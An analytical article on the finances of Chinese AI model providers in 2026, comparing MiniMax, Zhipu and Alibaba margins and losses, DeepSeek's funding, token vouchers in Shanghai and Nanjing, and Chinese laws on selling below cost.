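MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million, a gross margin of 17.9% (17.8% in some press reports) and an adjusted net loss of $293.0 million. The adjusted loss leaves out share-based pay, listing costs and changes in the value of some financial liabilities. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 953.9 million yuan (about $142 million), a gross margin of 26.4% and an adjusted net loss of 1.96 billion yuan. The table shows what each company spent for every 100 yuan of revenue.

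| First half of 2026, per 100 yuan of revenue | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sales | 82 | 74 |
| Selling and administration | 49 | 29 |
| Research and development | 255 | 223 |
| Adjusted net loss | 251 | 206 |

Neither company can end these losses soon by increasing sales at its current margin. MiniMax would need 17 times as much gross profit to cover its research, selling and administrative costs at their current level, and Zhipu would need nearly 10 times as much.

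MiniMax's gross margin fell by almost half in six months, from about 34% in the second half of 2025. The 34% is calculated by subtracting first-half results from the full-year figures in MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which gives a gross profit of $20.1 million on revenue of $79.0 million. MiniMax instead compares its latest margin with the 12.1% of a year earlier and credits the improvement to more efficient infrastructure. API and enterprise services rose from 30% of revenue in early 2025 to 63% in early 2026. That shift could explain the fall if MiniMax earns a lower margin on tokens than on its consumer products, but the interim results give only one margin for the two businesses.

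Zhipu reports the gross margin of its API business separately. It was −0.4% in the first half of 2025, so Zhipu was selling tokens for slightly less than they cost to serve. The margin was 18.9% for 2025 as a whole and 24.6% in the first half of 2026, when the API brought in 86.5% of revenue.

Zhipu also announced that its average API price had risen by about 101% since the start of 2026 and that its cost of serving a token had fallen by 80%. These figures are hard to reconcile with that margin. In 2025, Zhipu spent about 81 yuan for every 100 yuan of API revenue. After those changes, the tokens that brought in 100 yuan in 2025 would bring in about 201 yuan and cost about 16 yuan to serve, a margin of about 92%.

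Timing explains some of the gap, because Zhipu measured the price rise up to the announcement in late summer, while the margin covers January to June. Customers may also have moved to larger models, which would raise both the average price and the average cost. The 80% might cover only what engineers achieved with a given model and exclude the chips Zhipu had rented ahead of demand. Whichever explanation is right, a provider's claim that its serving costs are falling is weak evidence of its profit.

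Free offers cost these companies little compared with research. Zhipu says Ox Alpha, the free test version of GLM-5.3-Flash, processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days, well above the 44 trillion in earlier reports. Because 93% of the input was cached and there was very little output, those tokens would have cost customers less than 20 million yuan at list price. Zhipu spent nearly 12 million yuan a day on research in the first half of the year, so the sales it lost by giving away a record number of tokens were worth less than two days of research spending.

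Investors are funding the losses at both companies, which listed in January. At the end of June, MiniMax held $1.32 billion in cash and similar assets, enough for a little over two years of losses at the first-half rate. Zhipu held 4.0 billion yuan, enough for about one year, and had added 1.5 billion yuan of bank loans since December.

### What Alibaba's accounts leave out

Alibaba is far larger, and it reports its cloud business separately from its AI research. In the June quarter it combined its cloud division and T-Head, its chip designer, into a segment called AI Cloud and Compute Services. It put the model laboratories, the Qwen consumer app and the Qwen office software into another, AI Labs and Applications. The September figures below, the June quarter's capital spending and the laboratories' loss are from 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. The other June figures are from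 Alibaba's *2026年六月底止季度業績公告* (2026). Adjusted EBITA is profit before interest, tax and some non-cash items.

| Billion yuan | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| Cloud adjusted EBITA | about 5.8 | 8.8 |
| AI Labs and Applications adjusted EBITA | −13.9 | −10.5 |
| Both segments together | about −8.1 | −1.7 |
| Capital spending, whole group | 67.8 | 50.5 |
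| Free cash flow, whole group | −44.7 | −34.5 |

The cloud segment's margin was 14.5% in the September quarter, up from 12% in June, but this isn't Alibaba's margin on Qwen. The cloud division sells Qwen3.8-Flash, so the API revenue presumably counts as cloud revenue, while the laboratories bear the cost of developing the model. The laboratories also buy computing from the cloud segment for training and inference, so some of the cloud's revenue is money that Alibaba pays itself, at a price it sets. Combining the two segments' results avoids both problems and shows a small loss for Alibaba's AI and cloud businesses.

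Alibaba attributes the laboratories' loss, which tripled from a year earlier, to more spending on AI capabilities and the rising cost of serving the Qwen consumer app. The loss is therefore poor evidence that Alibaba sells API tokens below cost.

Alibaba doesn't disclose revenue, token volumes or a margin for Qwen3.8-Flash. The closest category it reports, AI-related products, brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the September quarter and apparently includes much more than token sales.

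Alibaba could sell the model below cost without the loss being noticeable in its accounts. If the model processed 10 trillion tokens a day, mostly cached input from coding agents, at the average price of 0.16 yuan per million estimated earlier for such work, Alibaba would take in about 147 million yuan a quarter, or 0.2% of its cloud revenue. If serving those tokens cost twice as much as customers paid, Alibaba would also lose 147 million yuan a quarter, about as much as the laboratories lose in a day and a half.

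iFlytek, another Chinese AI company, has taken a step that could make such figures visible. In June it moved its general-purpose models into a subsidiary with separate accounts, so that it can measure what it spends on them against what they earn, according to 钛媒体.

### Why Alibaba may accept a thin margin

Eberly reports in *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth* that Alibaba's managers described their strategy for the December 2025 quarter as "AI plus cloud". A company that uses Qwen through Alibaba's cloud will often keep its data there and pay for storage, databases and ordinary servers. If it spends 100,000 yuan a year on tokens and 900,000 yuan on other services at the segment's average margin, Alibaba earns about 130,000 yuan on the other services. Alibaba could sell the tokens at or somewhat below cost and still make money on the customer. MiniMax has no comparable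 cloud business to make up for low token prices.

Alibaba also needs Qwen3.8-Flash to run the standard mode of its own office software. Outside customers help keep the same machines in use.

But Alibaba can't run its whole cloud on thin margins. Chief executive Eddie Wu has kept a target of more than $100 billion in external cloud revenue and a 20% margin by 2030, and expects AI computing investments to pay for themselves within three years, 饶 reports. The margin therefore has to rise by more than five percentage points while sales grow. Chief financial officer Xu Hong said Alibaba would focus on its return on capital and try to make free cash flow positive again as early as possible, according to 第一财经. Wu expects this to happen in the second half of 2028. Alibaba could still meet these targets while selling a cheap Flash model if customers buy enough of its other services.

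Alibaba can afford the laboratories' loss for now. Its e-commerce group made an adjusted EBITA of 38.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, nearly four times that loss. Alibaba held 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June, and in August it sold new shares for 80 billion Hong Kong dollars to invest in AI. Computing capacity may become a tighter limit than money. Wu said that changing rules on exports of computing power might lead Alibaba to scale back its long-term plans for building data centers. If capacity is scarce, selling tokens cheaply uses chips that Alibaba could have used to serve other customers at higher prices.

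### DeepSeek's funding

DeepSeek doesn't publish accounts, so outsiders rely on press reports for information about its finances. According to media reports cited by 钛媒体, its annualized revenue is now above $1 billion, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier. Details of its second funding round came out on 30 October. The company raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan including the new money. State-owned investors' share rose from 2% in the first round to 27%, and the new shareholders include the chipmakers CXMT and SMIC.

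The money equals about 15 years of DeepSeek's revenue at the reported rate. It would cover losses the size of Zhipu's for about 27 years, though DeepSeek will surely spend it faster. Alibaba's capital spending came to 118 billion yuan in the June and September quarters alone.

With this funding, DeepSeek could sell below cost for a long time, but the funding isn't evidence that it does. The company's own figures for revenue per chip suggest a comfortable margin on serving its models. DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market and may apply by the end of the year. Its prospectus would be the first chance to compare its prices with audited costs.

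### The case for higher prices

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, defended his company's price increases at the 2026 Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing as a return to normal commercial value. He added that prolonged low-price competition doesn't help the industry develop, according to 证券日报.

Zhipu's announcement argues that a token's value depends on the task it is used for, so the same number of tokens can be worth several orders of magnitude more when a model repairs a security flaw than when it chats. This implies that customers should pay more for a more capable model even if it costs no more to run. Chen Xiaohua, the telecoms association researcher, instead attributed price differences to cost, telling 证券日报 that flagship models use far more memory and computing than light ones. Wu Qi, a researcher at the think tank 盘古智库, said that pricing by tier weeds out "false low prices".

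Zhipu's best evidence is that its token volume grew more than 40-fold while its average price doubled, so it evidently didn't need low prices to grow. However, its models improved a great deal in those months, and demand for coding agents was rising everywhere, as Moonshot's growth after launching Kimi K3 suggests. Nobody knows how much faster Zhipu would have grown at the old prices.

Zhipu also has a clear interest in the argument, since it lost more than twice its revenue in the first half of the year and has no online shops to pay for its research. It applies the argument mainly to its flagship. In its announcement, Zhipu positions GLM-5.3-Flash for frequent, cost-sensitive work and advertises it at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2, an older model that GLM-5.3-Flash outperforms. A customer choosing between GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash would see little sign that prices are returning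 to normal commercial value.

### The case for low prices

MiniMax says it aims to make advanced AI affordable at scale. It argues that inference that uses less compute also helps research, because the same machines can then run more experiments and more late-stage training. A business with thousands of small tasks may use a model for them only if the price is low enough.

Low prices may even reduce the cost per token, because heavier use spreads fixed costs over more tokens. Zhipu lists economies of scale first among the reasons its API margin improved, followed by higher prices and better engineering. Heavy use also produces training data. Zhipu collects records of long agent tasks, partly through its developer community, and filters them to train later models. A provider might sensibly accept a small loss on tokens that improve its next model.

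MiniMax's recent results show the limits of the argument about scale. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 2.4 times that of the second half of 2025, but its gross margin nearly halved. Growth may not lower the cost per yuan of sales if prices fall as fast as costs, or if new customers buy the least profitable product.

### Token vouchers

Several Chinese cities reduce what buyers pay without asking providers to cut prices. Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (2026) announced the city's scheme for the year on 30 April. The scheme offers model vouchers, also called token vouchers, to companies that operate in Shanghai and use AI models in fields such as finance, education, health care and self-driving vehicles. The vouchers cover API fees for another company's model on a cloud platform that has no ownership ties to the applicant. They can also support running such a model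 on the applicant's own machines.

Companies pay first and claim the subsidy afterwards. The audit form requires contracts, bank records and the number of tokens used. Projects that already receive other city subsidies don't qualify. The commission planned four rounds of applications for the year, the first from 8 to 27 May. Its notice doesn't give the subsidy rate.

Nanjing's vouchers are narrower. 证券日报 reports that only companies working on world models or on AI for robots and other physical systems qualify.

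If a city repaid a hypothetical 30% of the bill, a Qwen3.8-Flash customer would in effect pay 0.56 yuan per million input tokens and 1.89 yuan per million output tokens, while Alibaba would still receive 0.8 and 2.7 yuan. A low bill after a voucher therefore does not show that the provider is selling below cost. Vouchers may help providers keep prices up, because customers bear only part of any increase.

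Shanghai also offers vouchers for renting computing power, and companies that develop models can apply for them. The vouchers can lower a provider's costs, so the provider could charge less without making a loss.

### What the law says

Two Chinese laws restrict selling below cost but do not ban it outright. Article 14 of the Price Law, passed in 1997, forbids businesses from selling goods or services below cost to drive out competitors or monopolize a market, where this disrupts normal business and harms the state or other companies. Article 22 of the Anti-Monopoly Law, as amended in 2022, forbids a company with a dominant market position from selling below cost without a valid reason. That law presumes a company is dominant when it has at least half of the relevant market.

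A third law, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law as revised in 2025, forbids online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost, but it doesn't cover a provider that sets a low price for its own model.

The result of a case could depend on the definition of cost. The market regulator's 2023 rules on dominant companies focus on average variable cost, meaning costs that change with the quantity sold. For a model, that is roughly the cost of serving it and would exclude research. The state planning commission's 1999 rules on dumping used a much broader definition that included administrative, financial and selling expenses.

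Whether MiniMax and Zhipu sold below cost depends on the definition of cost. Both earn more than their cost of sales, so on average they probably pass the narrow test. The broad definition adds administrative, financial and selling expenses. Counting those, but not research, MiniMax spent 132 yuan for every 100 yuan of revenue and Zhipu spent 113, so both sold below cost. That alone wouldn't break the Price Law, since a regulator would also have to show that they meant to drive out competitors and did harm.

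Free trials are below cost by any definition, but under the 2023 rules, promoting a new product for a reasonable period is a valid reason to sell below cost. Zhipu's six-day free trial of Ox Alpha would be a good example of such a promotion.

Regulators have used the Price Law against technology companies. In March 2021 the market regulator fined five online grocery businesses, including ones run by Meituan and Pinduoduo, a total of 6.5 million yuan for selling below cost and misleading price claims. In July 2025 the government published a draft amendment to the Price Law that would refine the test for dumping, as part of its campaign against destructive price competition. No regulator appears to have publicly penalized an AI provider for selling a model below cost, although providers have been cutting prices, sometimes to zero, since 2024.

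It would be difficult to make a case against Alibaba for selling Qwen3.8-Flash below cost. Independent tests suggest that the model costs less to serve on recent Nvidia chips than Alibaba charges. If Alibaba runs it on older chips at a loss, a regulator would still have to show that Alibaba dominates the market or set its price to drive out competitors. On the day of the price cut, Zhipu was selling a similar model for half the price.
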